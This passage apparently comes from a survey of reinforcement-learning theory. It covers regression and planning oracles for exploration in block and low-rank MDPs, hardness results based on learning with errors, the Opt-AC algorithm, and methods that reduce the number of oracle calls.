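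Rohatgi and Foster's general algorithm stores a set of earlier observations. It returns to one of them at random, plays a random action, and trains a predictor to identify which stored observation and action led to the new observation. The stored observation appears only in the label, so the predictor needs just one observation as input.

The table shows which oracles are enough for exploration. The negative entries depend on cryptographic assumptions.

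| Problem | One-context regression | Two-context regression |
|---|---|---|
| Block MDP, deterministic transitions | Enough | Enough |
| Block MDP, ordinary episodes | Not enough | Enough |
| Block MDP, with resets | Enough | Enough |
| Low-rank MDP, ordinary episodes | Not enough | Open |

### Low-rank MDPs

In a low-rank MDP the agent sees the state, but there may be infinitely many states. The transition probabilities have the form

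T(x′ | x, a) = Σ φ_i(x, a) · μ_i(x′), summed over i = 1, …, d

where the functions φ_i and μ_i are unknown. Every block MDP fits this form with d = S·A.

Rohatgi and Foster proved that one-context regression is not enough here, even with resets. They relax the block MDP so that the probability of each next observation can depend on the observation itself as well as on the hidden states. Observations from the same hidden state then no longer get the same scores, so the grouping step fails. In their hard example, the hidden state specifies only which side of a plane the observation lies on. Regression takes polynomial time, but exploration doesn't if the continuous learning with errors problem is hard.

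Learning with errors resembles learning parity with noise, as *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) explains, but it uses arithmetic modulo a larger number q and errors that are usually small. Its hardness rests on problems about lattices. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which three independent researchers confirmed. The proof by Rohatgi and Foster uses secrets with far fewer coordinates than the observations, so it needs learning with errors to be hard even for some algorithms slower than polynomial time. It is unclear whether the attack is fast enough to affect the result.

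Algorithms for low-rank MDPs assume access to oracles, which *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) ranks by how many supervised-learning calls each takes to implement. In the table, which omits logarithmic factors, C ≥ 1 measures how well the available data cover the states, and ε is the permitted error.

| Oracle | What it computes | Calls | Accuracy needed per call |
|---|---|---|---|
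| Policy evaluation | The value of a given policy in a given model | 1 | ε²/H |
| Planning | The best policy's value in a given model | H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) |
| Constrained planning | The highest value over a set of models | 2^(d²)·H | ε²/(AC)^(2H) |

Constrained planning is a form of optimistic planning. With 3 actions, 20 steps and C = 1, the factor (AC)^(2H) is about 10^19, so planning needs extremely accurate regressions. All these figures describe the best known methods, and Huang and colleagues did not prove that planning has to be this hard.

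Their own algorithm, Opt-AC, uses only policy evaluation. In each round it fits a model to the data and adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations. It then works backwards from the last step, evaluating the policy for the remaining steps and choosing the action with the highest score. This takes at most H(H−1)/2 regressions per round, or 190 for 20 steps, plus the model fitting. The number of episodes is of order

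H⁵d³A² · log|Θ| / ε²

where Θ is the set of candidate models. The best earlier bound had d⁴ in place of d³, and the known lower bound is HdA/ε².

This doesn't contradict the hardness result by Rohatgi and Foster. Opt-AC assumes a known class for μ as well as for φ, and it treats fitting the entire model as supervised learning. Fitting the entire model is much harder than predicting one number from an observation, so the fitting may now be the hard part. Opt-AC also needs a way to sample states that covers every state the optimal policy visits in the fitted models. For images, sampling uniformly could make C enormous, which would require extremely accurate regressions.

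### Making fewer calls

Most algorithms call their oracles once per episode. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reduces this to on the order of H·log log T calls over T episodes when T is known in advance, and H·log T when it isn't. These counts apply to both the model-estimation oracle and the planning oracle. The algorithm keeps the same random mixture of policies for many episodes at a time, so each estimate uses independent data from one distribution. It also adds a penalty to the planning objective to keep the agent exploring.

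For tabular MDPs, the new algorithm's regret grows as √T, which is the best possible rate. The best earlier method of this kind needed on the order of H·S²·A·log log T planning calls. Ignoring constants, a million episodes with 20 steps, 10 states and 3 actions would take about 26,000 calls with that method and about 90 with the new algorithm. For linear MDPs, which are low-rank MDPs with known φ, the new algorithm needs the same number of calls, but its regret grows as T^(3/4).

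The results on low-rank MDPs and on oracle calls assume the agent sees the state, and the results on regression oracles are for block MDPs. None covers general POMDPs, where even one exact planning call is PSPACE-hard.
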